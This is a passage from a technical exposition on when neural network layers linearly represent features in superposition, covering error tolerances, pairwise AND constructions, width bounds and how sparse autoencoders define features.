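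Each reading is off by less than ε, so their sum s is off by less than 2ε. Neither formula magnifies this error, because ReLU(s − 1) never changes by more than s does, and ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is s clipped to the range 0 to 1. Two neurons therefore give both AND and OR to within 2ε. Subtracting AND from OR gives XOR (exactly one of the two is present), also to within 2ε.

If ε is below 1/4, two neurons can even remove the error. The sum s is above 2 − 2ε when both features are present and below 1 + 2ε otherwise, so the formula

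[ReLU(s − 1 − 2ε) − ReLU(s − 2 + 2ε)] / (1 − 4ε)

equals 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The division makes the weights very large as ε approaches 1/4.

The value 1/4 is also the smallest worst-case error a linear formula can have when it estimates the AND of f_1 and f_2 from exact readings of both. The formula (f_1 + f_2)/2 − 1/4 achieves this, with an error of 1/4 in all four cases. For any linear formula, the outputs for "neither" and "both" have the same total as the outputs for the two cases with one feature. The correct totals are 1 and 0, so the four errors add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least 1/4. With a tolerance above 1/4, a layer that merely stores the two inputs therefore counts as representing their AND, just as a layer that has computed it does. For XOR the correct totals are 0 and 2, so the same argument gives an error of at least 1/2 in at least one case.

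Separability alone does not guarantee this. For example, two features might have readings that run from 0 to 0.499 when absent and from 0.501 to 1 when present. The sum of the readings can be as high as 1.499 with only one feature present and as low as 1.002 with both, so no cut-off on the sum gives their AND.

Hänni and colleagues go further and state a theorem that for some pairs of separable features, no ReLU layer of any width makes the AND or the OR separable. Their example uses all points (x_1, x_2) in a square with coordinates from −1 to 1. Feature 1 is present when x_1 > 0, and feature 2 when x_2 > 0. The example doesn't work as printed, because both features are present exactly when the smaller coordinate is positive, and a ReLU layer can compute that coordinate as x_1 − ReLU(x_1 − x_2).

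Letting feature 2 be present when x_2 ≥ 0 repairs it. The point (0, 1) then lacks the AND and (1, 0) has it, but each has points with the opposite AND value arbitrarily close to it. Because the output of a ReLU network varies continuously, a reading that separated the two groups would have to equal the cut-off at both points and also be strictly lower at (0, 1) than at (1, 0), which is impossible. The points (0, −1) and (−1, 0) rule out the OR in the same way.

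This counterexample needs infinitely many inputs and a gap that shrinks to zero. For a finite number of distinct activation vectors, a wide enough layer can separate any labelling, though a small gap may require many neurons or very large weights. The practical reason to use the stricter definition is that it bounds the error two neurons will pass on. A companion theorem by Hänni and colleagues establishes only that AND and OR are ε′-linearly represented for some ε′, while the derivation above gives ε′ = 2ε.

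### When the definition is too easy to satisfy

The tolerance ε needs a numerical limit, because once it exceeds 1/2, every binary feature satisfies the definition in every layer. This is because a read-off that ignores the activation vector and always outputs 1/2 is off by exactly 1/2 on every input.

If the set of inputs is small enough, any feature counts as linearly represented, however small the tolerance. In a layer with d dimensions, a read-off vector and its constant have d + 1 adjustable numbers, so they can match any d + 1 values exactly if the activation vectors are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). With 4,096 dimensions, one could label 4,097 such inputs by tossing a coin, and the layer would represent the resulting "feature" with no error. With twice as many inputs, half of all possible labellings are still linearly separable. A test on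 a trained network therefore needs far more inputs than dimensions, or inputs that were not used to choose r_i.

The choice of X can also determine the outcome when the features are genuine. The one-dimensional layer from the previous section stores two features in opposite directions. If X includes the input with both features active, no reading of feature 1 has a smaller worst-case error than the constant 1/2, because that input and the empty one produce the same activation. If X allows at most one active feature, the best linear reading of feature 1 is a/2 + 1/4, which is off by 1/4 on all three remaining inputs. Excluding the collision therefore doesn't make the features accurately readable by a linear function, although a ReLU reads them perfectly on the same inputs.

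The definition does not limit the length of the read-off vector r_i. A feature whose vector has length 0.001 can satisfy it with an r_i of length 1,000. If X contains inputs with a residual along r_i, the definition accounts for the resulting read-off error. But on an input outside X, a residual of length 0.01 along r_i could shift the reading by 10. Limiting the length of r_i would prevent this.

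Without such a limit, an invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't affect whether the definition is satisfied, because the read-off vectors can change to compensate. This is an advantage over counting features by the norms of their vectors, since rescaling a layer can change that count.

### From overlaps to errors

In the additive model, overlaps between feature vectors roughly indicate the tolerance a layer can meet. Suppose all feature vectors have length 1, each serves as its own read-off vector, and every overlap is 0.05 in size. If ten features are active, the reading of an inactive feature is off by at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If the signs of the overlaps are random, they partly cancel, and the typical error is 0.05 × √10, or about 0.16.

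A definition that covers every feature and every input has to bound the largest error, not just the typical one. Ten random signs all agree about once in 512 times, so with 10,000 features, some 20 readings would be off by the full 0.5 on an ordinary input. The problem is worse if any ten features can be active together. About half of each feature's overlaps are positive, so on many inputs all ten active features push its reading in the same direction.

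To stay within ε on all such inputs, Garg and colleagues keep each overlap below ε/k, so that even k overlaps of the same sign cannot exceed the tolerance. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a weaker guarantee that tolerates larger overlaps. It fixes which k features are active and only then draws the feature vectors at random. The probability that interference pushes any of the m readings off by ε or more is at most

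2m exp(−dε²/(2k))

Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 features, ten of them active. If we choose the input before drawing the vectors, all the readings are within 0.3 of the truth with a probability of at least 99.8%. After drawing the vectors, though, we can find inputs with larger errors. The typical overlap between two features is 1/64, but the ten largest positive overlaps with a given feature add up to about 0.6. If those ten features are the active ones, the given feature's reading is off by about 0.6, which is worse than the error of 0.5 from always guessing 1/2.

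Vompa argues that networks typically operate in the first situation, one input at a time. The guarantee assumes, however, that which features are active is independent of how their vectors overlap. In a trained network, the data affect both. Training may limit the overlap between features that often occur together, but it doesn't do this for unusual combinations.

Vompa also divides the tolerance between two sources of error, giving a fraction α to noise in the activation vector and 1 − α to interference. This replaces ε² with (1 − α)²ε² in the formula above, which leaves out noise. In practice, only the sum of the two errors has to stay below ε, so a layer with little interference can tolerate more noise.

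### The matrix form of the condition

Hänni and colleagues also state their condition in terms of the matrix RΦ, whose entries are the products r_i · φ_j. They say that if the activation vector is exactly Σ_j f_j(x) φ_j, every entry of RΦ is within ε of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix. This follows when the read-offs use no constant and X contains, for each feature, an input on which only that feature is active. When only feature j is active, the reading for feature i is r_i · φ_j, and the true value is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise.

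Allowing a constant in the read-offs weakens the conclusion. If X also contains the input with no active features, subtracting its reading from the others removes the constant, but each of the two readings can be off by ε, so the table is only guaranteed to be within 2ε of the identity. The three vectors at 120 degrees reach this limit. With the read-offs shrunk by a third and a constant of 1/6, every reading was within 1/6 of the true value when at most one feature was active. The entries of the table are 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere, so each differs from the identity by 1/3, which is twice the reading error.

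If features never occur alone, the table may be far from the identity even when the readings are perfect. In the earlier example with cats, dogs and pets, the read-off for "mentions a cat" was (2/3, −1/3). Its products with the feature vectors for cats, dogs and pets are 2/3, −1/3 and 1/3. The errors cancel because a cat is always also a pet.

The converse fails because a table within ε of the identity guarantees an error below ε only when a single feature is active. With k active features, up to k entries contribute to the error, which can approach kε. In the example with overlaps of 0.05, the table is within 0.05 of the identity, but the readings can be off by 0.5.

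### Every pairwise AND in one layer

Hänni and colleagues study a task they call universal AND, in which a layer receives m binary features and must ε-linearly represent the AND of every pair. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, but a layer needs far fewer when few features are active.

In this construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two of its inputs are active. To read the AND of features i and j, one averages the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

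Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each connecting to a given input with probability 0.05, and three features are active. Any pair of inputs shares about 25 neurons.

| Active features | Average output of the shared neurons | Correct AND |
|---|---|---|
| i, j and one other | 1.05 | 1 |
| i and two others | 0.10 | 0 |
| Three others | below 0.01 | 0 |

The errors come from neurons that happen to connect to other active features as well. These figures are expected values, and with 25 neurons per pair some readings will be much worse. To keep every error small, Hänni and colleagues let the number of shared neurons grow with m. For a fixed k, they prove that a width of the order of (log m)⁸/ε² is enough. This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs but exceeds it when m is small. Ignoring ε and constant factors, (log m)⁸ is about 5 million for 1,000 features, ten times the number of pairs.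 For a million features it is about 1.3 billion, compared with 500 billion pairs.

The proof fixes an input and shows that a random layer fails on it with a probability that falls faster than any power of m. When k is fixed, there are only about m^k possible inputs, so for large enough m, some choice of weights works on all of them.

The inputs can themselves be in superposition. In that case, the layer estimates each feature with its read-off vector and feeds the estimates into the same construction, which limits how many features it can handle. The paper gives the required width as roughly √m in the theorem but m^(2/3) in the abstract.

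### Random layers pass as well

Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough ReLU layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases is very likely to represent all the pairwise ANDs. To read the AND of features i and j, one adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights for i and j have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of the rest, and rescales.

Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1. When only feature i is active, the weight for j has no effect, so both groups of neurons have an average output of about 0.40 and their difference is close to zero. When i and j are both active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. The averages become about 0.80 and 0.33, and rescaling makes their difference 1. Other active features add noise and shrink the difference, but a wider layer averages out more of the noise.

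The result extends to inputs in superposition if their activation vectors all have about the same length. Otherwise the network needs two more layers to equalise the lengths.

An ε-linear representation of a feature is therefore no evidence that training put the feature there or that the network uses it. A layer that represents f_1, f_2 and their AND also represents their XOR, because the XOR equals f_1 + f_2 − 2(f_1 AND f_2). Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Sam Marks's 2024 finding that linear probes can read XORs of arbitrary features in language models.

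Training can produce a different solution from the sparse construction. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes a network trained on universal AND in which every neuron helped compute every output. *Compressed Computation* (2025) gives a new one-layer construction for universal AND that extends to other logical operations.

### Errors across many layers

A deep network feeds each layer's outputs into the next, so errors can accumulate. If each layer doubles the error, as the simple AND formula can, an initial error of 0.01 grows to 0.64 after six layers, which is worse than the error of 0.5 from always outputting 1/2. Two neurons per feature could round every reading to exactly 0 or 1, but that would take more neurons than features and defeat the purpose of superposition.

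Hänni and colleagues instead design an error-correction layer in which features share the units that do the rounding. Each feature connects to a random set of units, with a random sign for each connection. Each unit adds up the signed readings of its features and uses eight ReLUs to round the total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. If the readings were exact, the total would already be a whole number, usually 0, 1 or −1, since few active features share a unit. As long as the errors add up to less than 1/3, rounding removes them completely. The next layer can then read each feature by restoring the signs of its units' outputs and averaging them.

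For example, with a million units and two million features, at most four of them active at once, the rule Hänni and colleagues use connects each feature to about 500 units and each unit to about 1,000 features. If the readings are typically off by 0.003, with random signs, the total error at a unit is about 0.003 × √1,000, or 0.1, which rounding nearly always removes. If the errors all had the same sign, they would add up to 3, and the unit would output the wrong number.

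The corrected features still interfere where their sets of units intersect. With four active features, each shared unit shifts a reading by 1/500, so the typical error is about 0.002. This error depends on how the new sets intersect, not on the incoming errors, so it doesn't build up from layer to layer.

This does not work under the same rule in a much smaller layer. With 4,096 units and 8,192 features, each feature connects to only 32 units, and shared units alone produce a typical error of about 0.03. At the next correction layer, each unit would add up the readings of 64 features. The typical total error would be about 0.25, and it would exceed 1/3 at nearly one unit in five. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their results are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as networks become very large.

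They show that a network can imitate a logical circuit with m features per layer, at most k of them active at any stage, by alternating AND layers with correction layers. The circuit can be very deep, and for fixed k the network's width grows roughly as m^(2/3). The guarantee leaves out a negligible fraction of inputs, so the representation is ε-linear on nearly every sparse input. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of such problems the width must grow at least as fast as about √m.

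Error estimates over many layers are easy to get wrong. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) revised an earlier scheme for packing many small networks into a large one after finding that its multi-layer calculations were wrong and the errors grew out of control. They trace most of the remaining error in the revised scheme to signals that leak from active small networks into those that should be inactive.

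## How many features each definition allows

Every definition of linear representation limits how many features a layer can hold. Researchers usually ask how many dimensions, d, a layer needs to hold m features when at most k are active at once. Garg and colleagues show that the answer depends on whether the features must be linearly represented or linearly accessible. In their terms, *linear representation* means that the activation vector is a sum of feature vectors with no residual. *Linear accessibility* means that a read-off vector recovers each feature to within ε, as in the definition of ε-linear representation. They prove that linear accessibility can require a much wider layer than linear representation does. Elhage and colleagues had treated the two as going together, reasoning that a neuron in the next layer can pick out any linearly represented feature.

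### Recovery by sparse optimisation

If features only have to be linearly represented, any decoding procedure is allowed. Recovering them is then a problem in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of weighted sums. In 2006 Candès, Donoho, Tao and others proved that a width of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover every k-sparse list of feature values exactly. The usual decoder, basis pursuit, picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activation vector. This favours lists with many zeros, and with suitable random feature vectors it picks the right one.

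One cannot expect to do much better at limited precision. There are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten active features from a million, so an activation vector needs about 178 bits to identify them. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for typical inputs with non-negative values, basis pursuit needs about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions when k of m features are active, or about 230 dimensions for the same ten features.

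A layer could use even fewer dimensions if it didn't have to represent features linearly. Vompa notes that a code could list the index numbers and values of the k active features, which takes about 2k numbers. But a small error in an index number would point the decoder to a different feature, while a small error in a sum of feature vectors changes each reading only slightly.

Basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem for each input, but a neuron in the next layer just computes a single dot product and applies a simple function to it. Garg and colleagues therefore ask how wide a layer must be for dot products alone to recover the features.

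### One linear map for every sparse input

Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² log m is enough for one fixed set of read-off vectors to recover the values of all m features to within ε on every input with at most k active features. Each active feature may take any value between −1 and 1.

The proof uses random vectors. Set each coordinate of each feature vector to +1/√d or −1/√d by tossing a coin, and let each feature vector serve as its own read-off vector. All the vectors have length 1, so a feature that is active alone reads correctly. The dot product of two different vectors is an average of d random signs, which is usually close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, gives

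P(|φ_i · φ_j| ≥ μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of features, so the probability that any pair overlaps by μ or more is at most m² exp(−dμ²/2). This is no greater than δ if

d ≥ (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

Setting μ = ε/k keeps the total error from k active features below ε and gives a width of order k² log m for a fixed ε.

For a million features, ten of them active, a tolerance of 0.25 and a failure probability of 0.01, the formula gives about 103,000 dimensions, or roughly ten features per dimension. The number of dimensions depends only on the logarithm of the number of features, so a trillion features would need only about 192,000 dimensions, or roughly five million features per dimension. The number of active features has a much larger effect, since doubling it quadruples the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the formula covers a million features only if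 they are active one at a time, because allowing two at a time requires 4,126 dimensions.

### Why the width must grow with k²

Better-chosen vectors might conceivably do much better than random ones, especially if the read-off vectors can differ from the feature vectors. Garg and colleagues show that they cannot. For a fixed ε, the width must be at least of order

(k²/log k) log(m/k)

which is smaller than the sufficient width by little more than a factor of log k. Shi and colleagues state the conditions as a tolerance below 1/2, a large m, and a k that is at least 2 and grows no faster than log m.

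The dependence on k² already follows from the Welch bound, a classical limit on how far apart vectors can point, which the first section gave in one form as the minimum ratio of interference to signal. Borobia and colleagues give a short proof that allows any read-off vectors. They rescale each r_i so that r_i · φ_i = 1. The matrix of products r_i · φ_j then has m ones on its diagonal and rank at most d. In any matrix of rank at most d, the square of the diagonal's sum is at most d times the sum of the squares of all the entries, so here the squares add up to at least m²/d. The diagonal contributes only m of this, so the squared interference averages at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), or about 1/d when m is much larger than d.

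In at least one row, then, the mean squared interference is about 1/d or more. If the layer reads every k-sparse input to within ε, the k largest positive entries in that row must sum to less than ε, and so must the absolute values of the k most negative entries. All the remaining entries are smaller than ε/k in absolute value. In a long row, the mean square therefore cannot be much above ε²/k², so d must be at least about k²/ε². Allowing for signals as low as 1 − ε reduces this bound to about (1 − ε)²k²/ε². For ten active features and a tolerance of 0.25, d must be at least about 900.

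Garg and colleagues use two further theorems to show that the width must also grow with m, which this argument does not show. Say that two features interfere if either disturbs the other's reading by more than ε/k. Each row of the table has fewer than 2k entries larger than ε/k in absolute value, since otherwise k of them would have the same sign, and activating those k features together would push the reading off by more than ε. There are therefore fewer than 2km interfering pairs. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and connections, implies that with so few pairs, one can choose m/(4k + 1) features that do not interfere with one another. Out of a million features with k = 10, that leaves at least 24,390.

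For these features alone, the table has entries above 1 − ε on the diagonal and no larger than ε/k elsewhere, so it resembles the identity matrix. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a table with n rows, ones on the diagonal and other entries smaller than η has rank at least of order log n/(η² log(1/η)). The rank cannot exceed d, so rescaling the diagonal to 1 and setting n = m/(4k + 1) and η = ε/k gives the lower bound on d. The constant factor is unspecified, so the bound does not give a minimum number of dimensions for a particular m and k.

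### Adding a bias and an activation function

A neuron adds a constant to its dot product and then applies a function such as a ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that this does not reduce the order of the required width if the function is non-decreasing. If ReLU(r_i · a + b_i) is higher on every input with the feature than on every input without it, then so is r_i · a. The decoder can therefore separate the two groups only if the feature is already linearly separable.

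Requiring separability for every k-sparse binary input takes nearly as much width as requiring accurate reading. We can rescale the readings so that each feature reads as 1 when it alone is active. The empty input reads as 0, so the cut-off between absent and present must lie between 0 and 1. If 2k other features each changed a reading by more than 1/(k − 1), at least k of these changes would have the same sign. If those were positive, k of them together would raise the reading above 1 when the feature was absent, and if they were negative, k − 1 of them would lower it below 0 when the feature was present. Either case would put the reading on the wrong side of the cut-off, so each row must again have few large entries, and the theorems of Turán and Alon apply as before.

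This is consistent with the earlier one-dimensional example, where a ReLU raised R² from 1/2 to nearly 1 but still failed on inputs where both features were active. Those inputs are too rare to affect the average much, but a guarantee for every input with k = 2 has to cover them.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives limits for both random and worst-case sets of active features, using the toy model's formula, ReLU(WᵀWf + b), as the decoder. The features are binary, and recovery succeeds if the output is positive for exactly the active features. When each feature is active independently at random, recovery succeeds with high probability for up to about d/log m active features, if the vectors have small overlaps and spread evenly over the space. When recovery must work for every active set of a given size, the limit for random Gaussian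 vectors falls to about √(d/log m). Recovering k active features therefore takes about k log m dimensions for random sets and about k² log m for worst-case sets. Both cases use the ReLU, so random sets need fewer dimensions because of the choice of inputs.

They find a slightly higher worst-case limit, of order √d, for equiangular tight frames, which are sets of unit vectors whose overlaps all have the same size and meet the Welch bound exactly. This limit has no logarithmic factor, but it is consistent with Garg and colleagues' lower bound. Such a frame in d dimensions has at most d(d + 1)/2 vectors, so when k is near √d, log m is at most about four times log k, and the two logarithms in the lower bound cancel up to a constant.

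### Fixing the active features in advance

Vompa's guarantee also has the smaller order, k log m, but with a purely linear decoder. When there is no residual, the bound from the previous section, which fixes the active features before drawing the vectors at random, guarantees a failure probability of at most δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The width grows with k instead of k² because k contributions with random signs typically add up to √k times the size of one. In the worst case they add up to k times the size of one, and a guarantee for every input has to cover that case.

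For a million features, ten of them active, the sufficient widths are as follows.

| Decoder | Inputs | Guarantee | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | Typical sparse inputs with non-negative values | Exact recovery | About 230 |
| Linear | One active set, fixed before drawing the vectors | All errors below 0.25 with 99% probability | About 6,100 |
| Linear | Every sparse input | All errors below 0.25 (random vectors achieve this with 99% probability) | About 103,000 |

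Under the guarantee for a fixed active set, each set of ten features in a layer with 6,100 dimensions fails for at most 1% of random choices of vectors. At least one choice of vectors therefore allows the layer to read at least 99% of all possible sets of ten correctly. With 4,096 dimensions, the formula for a fixed set allows six active features, compared with one when the guarantee must cover every input.

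The stronger guarantee accounts for only part of the gap between 6,100 and 103,000 dimensions. Checking overlaps pair by pair, as in the proof above, more than doubles the estimate compared with applying Vompa's bound to each possible active set, which also covers every input. Errors are largest when every active feature is 1 or −1, so it is enough to apply the bound to the 2.8 × 10⁵³ sets of ten features, with 1,024 combinations of signs for each. Making all these failure probabilities add up to at most 0.01 takes about 48,000 dimensions.

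Vompa tested the bound for a fixed active set in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per combination of settings. The bound was somewhat conservative, and an estimate based on the normal distribution matched the failure rates closely when failures were rare. In the example with a million features, such an estimate gives about 5,300 dimensions, compared with 6,100 from the bound.

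### Counting errors or forbidding them

Even when the active set is random, the required width depends on how one scores errors. Li and colleagues work out this dependence for a layer with random Gaussian feature vectors, from which one must read the AND of every pair of features. To compute the AND of features i and j, a unit takes the dot product of the activation vector with φ_i + φ_j and outputs 1 if the result exceeds a cut-off. Without interference, the result would equal the number of these two features that are active (0, 1 or 2), so the obvious cut-off is 3/2.

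One criterion for success is that the expected number of wrong outputs tends to zero as the layer grows. Another is that the probability of any wrong output tends to zero. When log k is negligible compared with log m, the required widths, in units of k log m, are as follows.

| Criterion | Cut-off at 3/2 | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors tends to 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Probability of any error tends to 0 | 8 | 2 |

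Changing the criterion alone halves the constant, from 16 to 8 or from 4 to 2, depending on the cut-off. Moving the cut-off accounts for the remaining factor of 4 in the reduction from 16 to 2.

The criteria differ because the outputs share readings. The pairs most likely to go wrong consist of one active and one inactive feature. If an active feature happens to have a very high reading, its pairs with many inactive features go wrong together. These occasions are rare but produce so many errors that they dominate the average. In one simulation with 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁶⁴, Li and colleagues found no errors in any of 4,096 random draws, although the expected number of errors per draw was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. (They sampled only the extreme readings, since nobody could construct so many vectors.)

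Interference typically moves the reading of an inactive feature away from zero by about √(k/d), and the largest of m such errors is about √(2k ln m/d). When only one feature in a pair is active, the two readings should sum to 1, so a cut-off of 3/2 tolerates an error of up to 1/2, which requires the width d to exceed 8k ln m. Moving the cut-off close to 2 nearly doubles the tolerated error and reduces the required width to about a quarter. This leaves little room for error when both features are active, but only k features are active, so their readings stray much less than the most extreme of the m inactive ones.

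This advantage is much smaller when k is not negligible. For a million features with ten active, Li and colleagues' full formulas give roughly 2,600 dimensions with the ordinary cut-off and 1,500 with the best one for counting errors, and 2,200 and 1,400 for forbidding them. The largest width is less than twice the smallest, although the formulas are only approximate for so few active features. If the active set can depend on the feature vectors, the required width for ANDs with a cut-off of 3/2 is again of order k² log m.

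### Storing features and computing them

In Li and colleagues' calculation, d is the width of the layer that holds the features, and each AND has its own output unit, so a million features would need about 500 billion output units. A network is more restricted if it has to fit its results into a next layer of limited width. Adler and Shavit show that the number of features such a network can compute grows roughly with the square of its width, while the number it can store grows exponentially for a fixed k.

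Counting the possible tasks gives a lower bound on the network's size. A network design that can compute any chosen list of ANDs must have different weights for different lists. With 10,000 input features there are about 50 million pairs, so it takes about 26 bits to specify which pair an output computes, and 26 million bits to specify a million outputs. A weight matrix with d rows, d columns and 8 bits per weight holds 8d² bits, so d must be at least about 1,800 for a single matrix to hold the whole specification.

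In general, computing m features in this way requires a specification of at least m log m bits, up to a constant factor, and so at least about √(m log m) neurons. A network with d neurons can therefore compute at most about d²/log d features. The bound applies to any activation function, and a version of it still holds if the network gives wrong answers on a constant fraction of inputs. The bound is weaker if the outputs can come in any order, in which case the specification in the example would take only about 7 million bits.

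Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit, with about √m log m neurons and no errors on inputs with at most two active features. Allowing k active features multiplies the number of neurons needed by a factor that grows roughly as 2^k. For most ANDs, the construction connects both input features to the same random set of neurons, which respond only when both features are active. It handles ANDs differently when they involve features that appear in very many pairs. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later found the shared-neuron method in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

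The limit is consistent with Hänni and colleagues' result that a layer can represent every pairwise AND with a width that grows only as a power of log m. Their layer always computes the same complete set of ANDs, so its weights do not have to specify which ANDs to compute. The read-off vectors contain the information about which AND to use, and they do not count towards the layer's width.

### What the bounds allow the vectors to look like

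The width bounds for linear reading restrict only the products r_i · φ_j, so they leave the vectors themselves a great deal of freedom. Garg and colleagues' construction from the first section, which started from nearly orthogonal unit vectors c_i, works for shared components of any length λ:

φ_i = c_i + λu and r_i = c_i + λv

The cosine between a feature's two vectors, φ_i and r_i, is then about 1/(1 + λ²), and the cosine between two different feature vectors, φ_i and φ_j, is about λ²/(1 + λ²). With λ = 10, these are about 0.01 and 0.99. The required width is still of order k² log m. If u and v each have their own extra dimension, r_i · φ_j is exactly c_i · c_j, so every reading stays the same and the layer needs only two more dimensions.

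Limiting the vectors' lengths restricts this freedom. A feature that is active alone must have a readout above 1 − ε, so if no vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's two vectors must be more than (1 − ε)/γ². With λ = 3, the vectors have a length of about 3.2, which makes this lower bound about (1 − ε)/10. The construction gives a cosine of about 0.1, close to the smallest possible at that length.

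If all the vectors have length 1, the tolerance also limits how close different feature vectors can be. A read-off vector r_i must lie within a certain angle of φ_i and be nearly at right angles to φ_j, which keeps φ_i and φ_j apart.

| Tolerance ε | Largest angle between a feature's two vectors | Smallest angle between two feature vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 41° | 34° |
| 0.1 | 26° | 58° |
| 0.01 | 8° | 81° |

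Unit length alone therefore doesn't make features nearly orthogonal. At a tolerance of 0.25, two feature vectors can still be only 34 degrees apart. (Garg and colleagues' own inequality covers shorter vectors as well and is looser, permitting a cosine of 0.99 at this tolerance.)

Low interference is not a sign of learned structure either, because random vectors have nearly the lowest interference possible. Borobia and colleagues measured how close sets of feature vectors come to the Welch bound on average squared interference when each feature has its best possible read-off vector. The best read-off for feature i picks up a total squared interference of 1/h_i − 1 from the other features, where h_i is a number between 0 and 1 called the feature's leverage. The leverages always add up to d, so total interference is lowest when they all equal d/m. In seven random sets, average interference was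 at most 0.05% above the bound.

Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published matrices from trained networks, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from layers of a language model, and found average interference between 0.55% and 20% above the bound. Sparse autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of a model came within 0.65% of the bound, so the extra interference must come from what the model had learned, not from the method of fitting the autoencoder. As more features become active at once, there is eventually some feature that no linear rule is guaranteed to detect. All 40 matrices reached this point with between 4 and 40 fewer active features than random vectors of the same shape. This limit assumes the worst-case feature values, so linear rules may still work on typical inputs at that point.

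The loss function had a larger effect in 400 small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained themselves. With squared error, interference was 19 to 32 times the bound, and at least one feature could not be reliably detected even when only one feature was active. Raising errors to the fourth power instead, which penalises large errors more heavily, brought interference to within about 0.02% of the bound. In the widest networks trained this way, which had 400 dimensions, every feature remained detectable with up to about ten features active.

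## What sparse autoencoders count as a feature

The definitions so far specify when a layer represents a given list of features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead start with activation vectors from a trained network and produce a list of directions, each with a value on every input. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) both assume that a language model's activation vector is roughly a sparse sum of unknown feature vectors, and use SAEs to try to learn those vectors.

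### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has n latents, usually many more than the layer has dimensions. Latent i has an encoder vector u_i and a bias b_i, which together read its value from the activation vector, and a decoder vector v_i, which writes the value back. In Bricken and colleagues' version, the SAE first subtracts a learned constant vector c from the activation vector a. The encoder then computes a value for each latent:

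z_i = ReLU(u_i · (a − c) + b_i)

The decoder uses these values to rebuild the activation vector:

â = c + Σ_i z_i v_i

Training adjusts all the vectors and biases to reduce the loss

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second term, an L1 penalty, encourages sparsity. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two. Decoder vectors have length 1 because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the vectors longer and the latent values smaller.

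If e(x) is the part of the activation vector that the reconstruction misses, then

a(x) = c + Σ_i z_i(x) v_i + e(x)

Apart from the constant, this is the additive model with latents in place of features. The features there are properties of the input that exist independently of the network. In a sparse autoencoder, training fits the latent values and the decoder vectors together to make e(x) small with few active latents.

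The researcher sets the number of latents in advance, so it does not measure how many features the model has. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer of a small language model, using 8 billion activation vectors. They mostly studied the SAE with 4,096 latents. A single latent in a smaller SAE often corresponded to several narrower latents in a larger one.

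### The variants now in use

The L1 penalty makes latent values too low. Suppose an activation vector, after subtracting c, is exactly s times one decoder vector. The loss for that latent is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2, so even the correct latent is λ/2 below its true value, s.

Shi and colleagues describe several designs that change this trade-off. Gated SAEs calculate separately whether a latent is active and how large its value is, and penalise only the first calculation. At many layers, they reconstruct as accurately as the original design with about half as many active latents. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latent values on each input. BatchTopK SAEs fix the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, so complicated inputs can use more. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, keep values above it unchanged, and set the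 rest to zero.

Two other designs change the SAE's training objective. In a Matryoshka SAE, the latents form nested groups, and each group must reconstruct the activation vector on its own. The smallest group might contain the first few hundred latents. End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation vector.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for its Gemma language models. The SAEs combine JumpReLU with a version of the Matryoshka loss. The collection also includes transcoders, which have the same encoder-decoder structure but predict a sublayer's output from its input. In the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, a transcoder's loss measures the error in this prediction.

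### A small activation error with wrong feature values

The definitions in earlier sections limit the error in the features' values. An SAE's loss instead penalizes error in the reconstructed activation vector, which can be small even when the feature values are inaccurate.

In the earlier two-dimensional layer with φ_1 = (1, 0), φ_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and φ_3 = (0, 1), the activation vector is (1, 1) when features 1 and 3 are active with value 1. The table compares three sets of latent values for this input, assuming an SAE that has learned all three directions exactly, with c = 0.

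| Latent values | Reconstruction | Length of activation error | Sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 (the true feature values) | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25, 1.25, 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0, 1.4, 0 | (0.84, 1.12) | 0.2 | 1.4 |

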